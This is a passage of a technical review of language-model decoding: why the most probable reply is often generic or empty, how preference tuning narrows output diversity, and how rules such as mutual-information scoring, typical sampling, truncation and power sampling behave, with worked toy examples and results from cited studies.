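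A stricter control would keep the original local model and train a separate network to score its replies against the same beam outputs. If this combination did as well as the logit version, local normalisation of the language model would not be the obstacle. Training the logits against randomly chosen human replies would test how much the beam outputs matter.

In Huang and colleagues' code-generation experiments, the local model scored 25.84 BLEU on CoNaLa, a small dataset of requests for Python code. Global training, again against beam-search output, raised this to 27.08. Keeping the local model and reordering its beam-search candidates with separately trained scorers raised it to 28.39. The reordering had the advantage of also using each candidate's length, but it outperformed global training without changing how the language model normalises its scores.

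### Energy-based language models

Researchers now usually discuss global normalisation under the name of energy-based models. Such a model gives each text $x$ a number $E(x)$, its energy, and texts with lower energy are more probable:

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}$$

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that ordinary language models fit this definition too, because the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to an energy. Treating a model as energy-based therefore does not by itself change its most probable text. A freely chosen energy can represent some distributions more simply, but Dai and Du note that inference then takes much more computation. For texts of unlimited length, it can also be hard to tell whether $Z$ is finite, as *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) warns.

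A residual energy-based model keeps an existing distribution $p_0$, such as a language model, and learns only a correction to it:

$$p(x) = p_0(x) \, \frac{\exp(-\tilde{E}(x))}{Z}$$

One way to use the correction is to draw several texts from $p_0$ and choose one with probability proportional to $\exp(-\tilde{E})$. The correction can depend on the whole text, so it can penalise a reply for being generic after the language model has written it. In the stock-reply example, the stock reply's lead of 53 to 1 over a specific reply would disappear if its energy were about 4 higher.

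The same formula applies when chat models are trained with reinforcement learning. This training usually increases a reward $R(x)$ for each text while penalising divergence from the original model. Blondel and colleagues explain that the ideal result is a residual energy-based model, with the reward in place of $-\tilde{E}$. Sampling from it directly is usually impractical, so training approximates it with a locally normalised model. Locally normalised chat models can therefore already reflect scores for whole texts. With a constant reward, the formula returns the original distribution, so any change in the most probable reply comes from the reward.

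Another approach keeps local normalisation but gives the model more information about what might come next. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* trains a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next word using continuations written by a simpler model. The continuations are direct evidence of what can follow a prefix, which an ordinary local model has to infer. On several tasks, the resulting model outperformed ordinary Transformers that had more parameters.

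Energy-based Transformers use the idea at a smaller scale. They start from a guess at the next token and improve it by repeatedly lowering its energy. *Transformers Energized*, a summary of the research, reports that they needed about ten times as much computation as ordinary Transformers to reach the same perplexity, although their perplexity improved 3% faster as computation increased. Because these models still predict one token at a time, the results do not test normalising over whole texts.

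Whole-sequence training does not require global normalisation either. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) have a language model write complete continuations and train it until the statistics of those continuations match those of reference texts. They compare the texts by their features, as they explain in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, so a continuation need not repeat the reference word for word. In their experiments, the method matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, without needing the checker, and improved perplexity. The method changes the training objective, but the model still generates text one token at a time.

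## Open-ended tasks, closed tasks and preference-tuned models

If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 when asked for the capital of Australia, sampling returns that answer 95% of the time, so searching for the most probable answer instead makes little difference. When the same model writes a story, every possible story may have a probability below one in a billion, so the most probable story can be very unlike those that sampling produces.

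Entropy limits how rare the mode can be. Min-entropy is never larger than entropy, so if the distribution over whole texts has an entropy of $H$ bits, then

$$\max_x p(x) \ge 2^{-H}$$

If a distribution has an entropy of 0.1 bits, its mode has a probability of at least 0.93. Below 1 bit, the mode has more than half of the probability, so if it is a good answer, no distractor can outrank it. At 50 bits, the mode's guaranteed minimum probability is only about 1 in $10^{15}$, and a rare stock reply or an empty output can easily outrank every good text.

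Results on real tasks fit this pattern. When LLaMA-7B's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, cite a study of grammatical error correction by Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar. In that task, the input nearly determines the output. A few outputs had most of the probability, and the most probable output did not have the faults it has in translation.

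### Translating from part of a sentence

Translation and story writing differ in output length, model size and training data as well as in the number of valid outputs. To vary the number of valid outputs without these other differences, Riley and Chiang made translation gradually more open-ended. They cut each source sentence to a fixed percentage of its length, from 100% down to 0% in steps of ten percentage points, but kept the whole English translation as the target. A system that receives only the first tenth of a German sentence still has to write a complete English one, and a translation of any sentence with that beginning is valid.

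They trained systems with the same architecture and settings at every percentage, using about 206,000 German–English and 231,000 Chinese–English sentence pairs from TED talks. They then decoded with beam widths from 1 to 20 and no length normalisation.

Repetition increased steadily as Riley and Chiang cut more of the source sentence. Given the full sentence, the systems repeated themselves no more than human translators did. One test sentence described the journalist Steve Lopez hearing beautiful music in Los Angeles. Given 20% of it, beam search repeated the phrase "the first person in the world" three times. Given 10%, it had Lopez say "You know, I'm not going to be here." Riley and Chiang remark that the outputs became increasingly boring, although they did not measure this. No decoder could have recovered the mention of music from 10% of the sentence, but sampling might have produced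 some other detail.

Unexpectedly, as the source became shorter, the sentences from greedy search became increasingly too long and those from wide beams increasingly too short. Researchers report overly short outputs mainly in translation, perhaps because they rarely use beam search for open-ended tasks.

Riley and Chiang point out that a model with no access to context would fail in both ways. Suppose it gives "the" a probability of 0.05 and the end token 0.04 at every step, with every other word less likely. Greedy search then writes "the" forever. But the most probable complete text is empty, because "the" followed by the end token has a probability of 0.002. Riley and Chiang suggest that their networks may still be too insensitive to context.

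Riley and Chiang drew 1,000 ordinary samples for each test sentence. The samples had about as much repetition as the human translations and were nearly the right length, however much of the source the researchers had cut. The model's distribution as a whole was therefore much closer to human translations in both respects than its most probable outputs were.

Cutting the source also makes the length of the translation harder to predict. Wang and colleagues attribute beam search's poor fit with open-ended tasks to unpredictable length, so Riley and Chiang's experiment cannot show whether the problem comes from that or from the number of valid outputs.

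### Why label smoothing made little difference

Cutting the source raises the entropy of the output, so Riley and Chiang tested whether higher entropy alone would cause the same faults. They used label smoothing, which trains a model as if the next token were sometimes random. This raised the entropy considerably however much of the source was cut, but hardly changed the repetition and length of the beam-search outputs. They concluded that some other property of open-ended tasks must matter, but did not identify it.

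The difference between entropy and min-entropy may explain the result. With 10% smoothing, as in MarianMT, and a vocabulary of 30,000, the probability of a token that was certain falls from 1 to about 0.9. The entropy of that step rises from zero to about 2 bits, but the token's surprisal, which is the step's min-entropy, rises by only 0.15 bits. The log-probability of every other plausible token also falls by about 0.15 bits, so texts of equal length keep almost the same ranking. Cutting the source spreads the probability over many plausible tokens, which lowers the scores of some texts much more than others.

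On this reading, the experiment is evidence against entropy as the right measure, but not against the argument that a text's score falls at points where many continuations are plausible.

Label smoothing could still affect exact search. In the same example, it gives the end token a probability of at least 1 in 300,000 at every step, including the first. A beam of 20 would almost always drop an empty output that improbable, but exact search would not. Riley and Chiang note that a 2021 study by Peters and Martins found that label smoothing affects the length of the mode.

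### How tuning narrows the choices

A request for a story has many valid answers, but a chat model may give only a few of them. Yang and colleagues found that, with the same sampler, tuned models typically had a branching factor (the effective number of next tokens) two to five times lower than base models.

Tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers ranked by preference. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model wrote stories, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%.

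Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly steers a model towards predictable continuations it had already learned. To test this, they had a small tuned model supply single words whenever a large base model gave no next token a high probability. Most of these words came early in the text, and the base model's branching factor fell afterwards. Some openings lead to predictable continuations, as in the search for the most probable text, but here tuning makes the model produce them more often.

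Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three training routes. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, at temperature 0.6 with nucleus sampling at $p$ = 0.95. They measured diversity as how much the outputs differed in meaning, using sentence embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, where RL means reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

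| Training route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | | | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's SFT examples all came from two other reasoning models, while the Instruct model's examples came from more varied sources. Instruct training started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, yet its own SFT stage recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore emphasise the training data rather than the method. Making the Think models answer without reasoning did not restore the diversity.

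On story prompts, the Think model used more varied vocabulary than the base model, but the effective number of different stories among 16 was only about 2.6, compared with 6.9 for the base model. A GPT-4.1-mini judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared just the correct answers, only 38% of the fall in diversity remained on a set of programming problems. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% remained, so the tuned models did give a narrower range of good answers there.

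Tuning also lowers the perplexity of a model's stories under an outside model. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had each version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, another open model, write 20 stories for each of ten prompts with the same sampler. They scored each family's stories with the other family's base model. The average surprisal per token corresponds to a perplexity of 8.2 for the stories from Zephyr's base model and 5.0 for those from the fully tuned version. For OLMo-2, the figures are 6.8 and 5.9.

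They did not score human stories. Base models' samples tend to be more surprising than human text, so lower perplexity could mean fewer mistakes as well as more conventional stories.

### How much the decoder still matters

If a tuned model has few plausible next tokens, changing the decoder should have less effect. Yang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, where each model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The table compares accuracy under fairly cautious sampling and under pure sampling.

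| Model | Temperature 0.6, $p$ = 0.9 | Pure sampling | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |

Tuned models lost less than base models of the same size. Yang and colleagues put the loss at typically under 10%, but the small tuned Llama lost twice that. Each question has only one correct answer, but there can be many ways to reason towards it, and an unlikely token at any step can introduce a mistake.

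These results compare two ways of sampling and do not include greedy or beam search. Riley and Chiang cite a 2022 study by Wiher, Meister and Cotterell that directly compared sampling with searching for probable text. Search worked better on more constrained tasks such as translation, and sampling worked better on more open-ended ones such as stories. Tuning may have narrowed that difference, since a tuned model's samples are already closer to its most probable text.

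### Similar answers without a search

Generic text can also appear when the decoder samples instead of searching for the most probable output. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages. For each request, they sampled 50 answers from each model at temperature 1, using nucleus sampling with $p$ = 0.9. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the answers' embeddings was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

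Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues used a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 from randomly paired answers. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remained, but it was much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

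The ideas in the answers are easier to interpret than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and in 90.2% of those that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models.

The river metaphor can be worded in many ways, so each exact text may be rare, but sampling returns the idea often because the probabilities of those wordings add up. In contrast, the search chose the stock reply "I don't know" because it had a single wording. A search for the most probable text cannot explain how often the metaphor appears, because no such search was run. Nucleus sampling, which can discard up to 10% of the probability at each step, may have contributed by removing less common openings.

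People may also choose the river often. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither study has a human comparison; Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Time also drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tested.

The models could still produce other ideas. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could classify. That share fell to about 34% under the most effective rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers became impossible to classify.

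### Raters and familiar text

Preference tuning may favour familiar answers because human raters favour them. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference among raters typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct and measured how probable each answer was under a base model. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. An answer's predicted chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in log-probability between it and the other answer was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

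When two answers are equally correct, the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful, so the result does not prove that raters value familiarity itself. In a broader test on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what such a bias would do to a model. Suppose the reward for a text is its real usefulness $u(x)$ plus $\alpha$ times its log-probability under the original model $p_0$. If training maximises this reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for diverging from $p_0$, the ideal result is

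$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)^{1+\alpha/\beta} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{u(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally useful texts, this is the power distribution that Karan and Du proposed for sampling, with an exponent of $1 + \alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. In the earlier example, that would raise the stock reply's probability from 5% to 73% if raters found it as useful as the specific replies. Ordinary sampling from the tuned model would then usually return the stock reply, because training had already applied the preference for probable whole texts.

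The measured typicality bias may be too weak to explain the loss of diversity. The derivation uses a text's total log-probability, but the estimate of $\alpha$, about 0.57 with one of the base models, is based on the average log-probability per token. For a reply of 100 tokens and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent would be 1 + 0.57/(100 × 0.1), or about 1.06. Typicality bias in preference ratings also can't explain diversity lost during SFT, which uses example answers and no ratings. In Olmo 3, SFT caused most of the loss.

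Some developers use language models as judges in place of human raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether tuning also makes these judges favour predictable stories. In their best estimates, tuning increased no model's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point, but they could not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs of stories that differed most.

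### Separating tuning from search

Researchers can isolate the effect of tuning by giving a base model and its tuned version the same prompts and the same sampler. Both models normalise locally and neither run uses search, so if the tuned model's answers are more generic, the further training must be the cause. Researchers can measure the effect of search by comparing samples and beam-search output from the same model.

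The prompt format has to match as well. Nik Khah and Bahreini used the same plain prompt at every stage, without the formatting that chat models normally receive. Pure sampling would be the best decoder for this comparison, because a low temperature or a truncated distribution can hide rare answers. But base models make more mistakes under pure sampling, so the comparison should count only acceptable answers, as Karouzos and colleagues did for tasks whose answers can be checked.

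Tuning can change a model's probabilities without changing the output of search. Suppose tuning raises the probability of "I don't know" from 5% to 30%, while the 1,000 specific replies still share the rest equally. Sampling would then return "I don't know" six times as often, but exact search would return it every time, both before and after tuning.

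## Decoding rules that replace or redefine the maximum

Exact search returns "I don't know" whenever that reply is the most probable, even if people rarely write it. A decoder can avoid this by scoring replies differently, by preferring tokens of average surprisal, or by sampling from a truncated or sharpened distribution. These methods differ greatly in how they treat low-entropy branches, where the rest of the text is easy to predict.

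### Subtracting the context-free probability

"I don't know" is a probable reply to almost any message. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2016), Li, Galley and colleagues therefore proposed ranking replies by mutual information, which measures how much the message raises a reply's probability. The score of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ is

$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

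Here $p(y)$ is the reply's probability without the message, and $\lambda$ sets how much of $\log p(y)$ to subtract. With $\lambda = 0$, the score is the ordinary log-probability.

Suppose a traveller asks what to do about a cancelled flight to Lisbon, and the model gives two possible replies these probabilities:

| Reply | With the message | Without it | Score at $\lambda$ = 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
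| I don't know | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.16 |
| Ask the airline to rebook you through Porto | 0.00095 | 0.0000001 | +1.59 |

Given the message, the stock reply is 53 times as probable as the specific one, but the specific one scores higher for any $\lambda$ above about 0.30.

The chain rule applies to both probabilities, so the subtraction works token by token. After "I don't", the word "know" is about as predictable without the message as with it, so at $\lambda = 1$ it adds almost nothing to the score. A low-entropy branch therefore has no advantage if it is predictable regardless of context, but its advantage grows if the message is what makes it predictable. In the extreme case, the reply is a copy of the message. If the model copies 1% of the time and the message has a context-free surprisal of 50 bits, the copy scores +18.4 at $\lambda = 0.5$, far above both replies.

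Subtracting too much can also reward bad writing. By Bayes' rule, at $\lambda = 1$ the score ranks replies by how probable they make the message, and a garbled reply that mentions airlines and Porto may score as high as a fluent one. A decoder that only reranks finished candidates can choose a good, specific reply only if one is already among them.

Contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison at every step, so it needs no list of candidates. In the survey *Beyond Tokens*, Wang and colleagues give its general form, which combines two sets of logits:

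$$p(v \mid u) = \text{softmax}\big(z^+ + \alpha (z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

In context-aware decoding, $z^+$ comes from the model given the context and $z^-$ from the same model without it. Other versions contrast two different models, such as one that writes the desired kind of text and one that writes toxic text.

### Tokens of average surprisal

Locally typical sampling draws each token from a restricted set instead of searching for a maximum. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) hypothesise that each word in natural text carries about as much information as a reader would expect at that point. At each step, their decoder computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how close their surprisal is to it. It keeps the closest tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $\tau$, then renormalises and samples.

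After "She opened the", the toy model's next-word distribution has an entropy of 1.75 bits. The word with the surprisal closest to that value is "letter", at 2 bits, followed by "door", at 1 bit. With $\tau = 0.2$, the decoder keeps only "letter" and drops "door", the most probable word.

This rule does not penalise open choices. The 512 equally likely surnames after "Mr" each have a surprisal equal to the entropy, so all are perfectly typical. When one token is nearly certain, the decoder keeps it. It therefore follows low-entropy branches without favouring them, but it can get stuck in a repetition loop, as nucleus sampling can.

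To support the hypothesis, Meister and colleagues measured human text for three tasks and found that the difference between a word's surprisal and the entropy was centred near zero. As with the human stories scored earlier, this may only mean that the models match human text well. It also gives no sign that writers avoid obvious words more than the models predict, although the conjecture from Grice suggests they would.

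They tested the decoder on stories from GPT-2 Large and news summaries from BART. For each decoder and task, five people rated each of 200 outputs on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the stories' perplexity under the model that generated them, along with a measure of repetition and the average ratings.

| Text | Story perplexity | Story repetition | Story rating | Summary rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
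| Human | 16.33 | 0.28 | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Pure sampling | 25.67 | 0.26 | 4.13 | 4.29 |
| Top-k, $k$ = 30 | 7.07 | 0.35 | 4.13 | 4.31 |
| Nucleus, $p$ = 0.95 | 11.65 | 0.30 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Typical, $\tau$ = 0.2 | 14.25 | 0.30 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| Typical, $\tau$ = 0.95 | 11.59 | 0.31 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
| Beam search, width 5 | | | | 4.35 |

The ratings hardly distinguish the decoders from one another or from human writers. Standard errors were 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries, so typical sampling's lead on stories could be due to chance. It had a clearer advantage in repetition, which stayed near the human level for most values of $\tau$, whereas many values of $k$ and $p$ produced repetitive stories. The figures for pure sampling may be unreliable, because the paper reports almost the same perplexity at a temperature of 0.5, where it should be far lower. On summaries, whose content is constrained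 by the article, beam search had the highest rating despite a perplexity of only 1.39.

### The entropy of what comes next

The typical rule considers only the next token. Ahmed and Singh proposed a decoder called EPIC that also considers the entropy of what follows. It reweights each candidate token $v$ after a prefix $u$ by

$$q_\alpha(v \mid u) \propto q(v \mid u) \, \exp\big(-\alpha \, H_k(uv)\big)$$

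where $q$ is the model's distribution and $H_k(uv)$ is the entropy of the $k$ tokens that would follow. They choose $\alpha$ for each task by making held-out text as probable as possible. This also makes the average lookahead entropy of the model's choices match that of the choices in the held-out text.

A positive $\alpha$ favours low-entropy branches, and a negative one favours high-entropy branches. In the stock-reply example, no uncertainty remains after the stock reply's first token, while 9.97 bits remain after the token that begins the specific replies. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the largest value Ahmed and Singh encountered, the chance of the stock reply would rise from 5% to 17%. With $\alpha = -0.2$, it would fall to 1.3%. A model whose samples are too surprising, as GPT-2's are, would normally need a positive value, so correcting its entropy could make generic replies more common.

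With a fixed $\alpha$, a token's weight can only fall or only rise as entropy increases, so the method can discourage either low-entropy repetition or high-entropy gibberish, but not both. Ahmed and Singh nevertheless describe it as steering away from both.

On story prompts, with ChatGPT-5 as the judge, EPIC won 58% of comparisons against min-p sampling, another truncation method. Top-k sampling won 54% against min-p, nucleus sampling 51% and typical sampling 43%. On a random subset of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, EPIC solved 85.37%, compared with 79.27% for greedy search and 74.39% for nucleus sampling. Every percentage reported for this test is a multiple of 1/82, so the subset probably had 82 problems, of which EPIC solved five more than greedy search.

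Both papers raise the objection that ordinary sampling already produces typical text, but argue that the model is imperfect, so its typical text may differ from typical human text.

This reply works better for EPIC, which adjusts the model to match held-out text. Locally typical sampling targets the model's own entropy at each step, which may also be wrong. Its output can also fall outside the typical set. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, heads has a surprisal closer to the entropy than tails does, so with $\tau$ at 0.7 or below the decoder always produces heads, which gives the mode. Ahmed and Singh did not report a comparison with pure sampling, although it would test the objection most directly.

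### Renormalising after truncation

Top-k, nucleus and typical sampling discard some tokens at every step and rescale the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. One could instead discard every text that contains a token these methods would discard, then rescale once over the remaining texts. Kempton and Burrell show the difference with a model that continues "The cat sat on" for two steps, keeping the two most probable tokens at each step.

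The model gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and "the" a probability of 0.3. After "a", the two most likely words, one of which is "fence", each have a probability of 0.1. After "the", the two most likely words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2.

| Continuation | Original | Rescaled at each step | Rescaled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fence | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| a + the other word | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
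| the + the likelier word | 0.18 | 0.563 | 0.692 |
| the + the less likely word | 0.06 | 0.188 | 0.231 |

Rescaling at each step gives "a" a probability of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and then "fence" a probability of 0.5, which multiply to 0.125. Rescaling once divides 0.01 by 0.26, the combined probability of the four surviving texts, which gives 0.038.

Kempton and Burrell call this difference local normalisation distortion. Under step-by-step rescaling, a text's probability is its original probability divided by the product of the amounts kept:

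$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t Z(y_{<t})}$$

$Z(y_{<t})$ is the total probability of the tokens kept after truncation at step $t$. It is small where the distribution is flat, because the few tokens kept have little of the total probability, and dividing by a small number raises the text's probability more. The decoder keeps 0.2 of the probability after "a" and 0.8 after "the", so the division multiplies the probability of texts beginning with "a" by a factor four times as large.

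Renormalising after truncation favours texts with open choices, which is the reverse of the preference in the label-bias argument. If top-k sampling keeps 40 of 512 equally likely surnames after "Mr", the surprisal of each remaining surname falls from 9 bits to 5.3. The surprisal of "you" after "thank" is only 0.15 bits before truncation, so it can fall by no more than that.

Rescaling once may not be the better choice. In the original model, "the" is three times as probable as "a". Step-by-step rescaling preserves that ratio, whereas rescaling once raises it to twelve, because more of what follows "a" is forbidden. The higher ratio is right if the forbidden words are mistakes, since a text that begins with "a" would then usually contain one. If they are merely uncommon, like most surnames, rescaling once lowers a prefix's probability because it has many good continuations.

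Kempton and Burrell measured the distortion with Llama 2-7B, using 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts per setting. They matched the settings so that each decoder rescaled by about the same amount on average. The table gives the median factor by which step-by-step rescaling changed the relative probability of the two texts in a pair, compared with rescaling once.

| Strength | Top-k | Temperature | Nucleus |
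|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ($k$ = 5, $T$ = 0.91, $p$ = 0.77) | 5,600 | 74 | 11 |
| Medium ($k$ = 50, $T$ = 0.95, $p$ = 0.88) | 27 | 11 | 2.9 |
| Weak ($k$ = 150, $T$ = 0.99, $p$ = 0.96) | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Nucleus sampling causes the least distortion because it keeps a similar share of the probability at every step, while the share top-k keeps depends on how flat the distribution is.

Kempton and Burrell also measured quality by log-probability and diversity by entropy. For a given entropy, rescaling once produced more probable text than rescaling at each step. Top-k normally does worse than nucleus sampling on this comparison, but the two did equally well when rescaled once. Kempton and Burrell conclude that local normalisation has a "profoundly negative effect" on generated text. However, they prove that rescaling once maximises the sum of these two measures, so its advantage follows from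 how they define quality. They collected no reader ratings, which can fall while log-probability rises, as the likelihood trap shows.

The test texts had only 15 tokens because rescaling once takes so much computation. The method draws whole texts from the model and discards any that contain a forbidden token. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, about one text in five survives at 15 tokens and about one in 38,000 at 100 tokens.

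Because of this distortion, lowering the temperature to zero gives greedy search instead of the mode. Kempton and Burrell treat this as a sign that the distortion is harmful, since people put so much effort into searching for the most probable text. But the distortion is an advantage where the mode is empty, repetitive or generic.

### Sampling from the sharpened distribution of whole texts

Power sampling draws whole texts in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$. In the earlier example, setting $\alpha = 4$ made the stock reply almost certain. But Karan and Du use that value for reasoning, and a toy problem from *Scalable Power Sampling* illustrates why it can work there.

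A model is given the problem 2 + 2. It plans with probability 0.4 and guesses with probability 0.6. Its answer is correct 95% of the time when it plans and 55% of the time when it guesses.

| Text | Original | Temperature 0.25 | Power, $\alpha$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, correct | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, wrong | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, correct | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, wrong | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
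| All correct answers | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

A low temperature makes guessing even more likely because it sharpens the distribution at the first step without accounting for later steps. The power distribution favours planning because one text holds nearly all of the planning branch's probability.

The preference that makes replies generic helps with mathematics problems because, as Karan and Du argue, a bad step tends to leave the probability split among many unlikely continuations. In a story, by contrast, an open prefix can have many good continuations. A mathematics problem also needs only one correct answer, so nothing is lost if the decoder returns it every time.

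The advantage depends on the correct solution having one dominant wording. If the model could write the plan in two equally likely ways, each correct version would have a probability of 0.19. The power distribution would then give planning a probability of only 13%, and its accuracy would fall from 86% to 73%.

Nobody can sum $p(x)^\alpha$ over all texts, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts. It works as follows:

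1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, using low-temperature sampling.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, which turns the text $x$ into a candidate $x'$.
3. Accept the candidate with the probability given below, or keep the old text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then fix the result and start the next block.

$$\min\left\{1, \; \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha} \frac{r(x \mid x')}{r(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

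Here $r(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of producing $x'$ by rewriting $x$. The total over all texts appears in both the numerator and denominator of the first ratio, so it cancels. With enough repetitions, the algorithm would sample from the power distribution exactly. At these settings, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

*Scalable Power Sampling* replaces the repeated rewriting with lookahead. It takes eight candidates for the next step, has the model write eight continuations of each, and uses the continuations' probabilities to estimate how much to favour each candidate. This was up to ten times faster than the rewriting. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead extends many texts in parallel, periodically dropping those with low weights and duplicating the others. It reports accuracy similar to Karan and Du's method at 7 to 40 times the speed.

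The table gives results from *Scalable Power Sampling* for the base model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The last row shows results for a version of the model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
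| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Most probable of 32 samples | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| Majority vote of 16 samples | 67.0% | 74.2% | 28.2% |
| Power sampling by rewriting | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Power sampling by lookahead | 70.8% | 75.6% | 34.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Most of the improvement on mathematics comes from lowering the temperature, and power sampling adds about eight points. GPQA has 198 questions, so a three-point difference is about six questions. The ranking also changes with the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a majority vote solved 78.9% of the mathematics problems, more than either form of power sampling (74.8% and 75.8%) and slightly more than reinforcement learning (78.5%).

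Karan and Du also tested power sampling on general requests, such as asking for recommendations, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against GPT-4-turbo's own replies from 7.05% to 8.59%, while a low temperature reduced it to 5.29%. This suggests that power sampling can also help on tasks without a single correct answer, but win rates do not measure whether replies to different requests became more alike.

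### Variety among the solutions

Pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts solves, is a standard measure of diversity in reasoning. Karan and Du found that power sampling beat the model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics for every $k$ above one, and matched the base model when $k$ was large. *Scalable Power Sampling* also counted repeated answers among eight attempts at each of 100 problems. The repeat rate was 58.3% at low temperature, 62.5% with power sampling and 83.3% after reinforcement learning. Correct answers to the same problem count as repeats, so more accurate methods should have higher rates. But reinforcement learning was only about three points more accurate than power sampling on this benchmark, too little to explain its much higher repeat rate.

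Some of this diversity may exist because the samplers do not sample accurately from the power distribution. That distribution should favour short texts, yet Karan and Du's outputs averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss found that the rewriting method at high $\alpha$ accepts a candidate mainly when it is more probable than the current text. The parallel method also lost most of its variety, and one run with 64 texts ended with only six distinct beginnings. A simpler method that kept the most probable partial texts and duplicated them did almost as well on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 70.0% against 70.6%.

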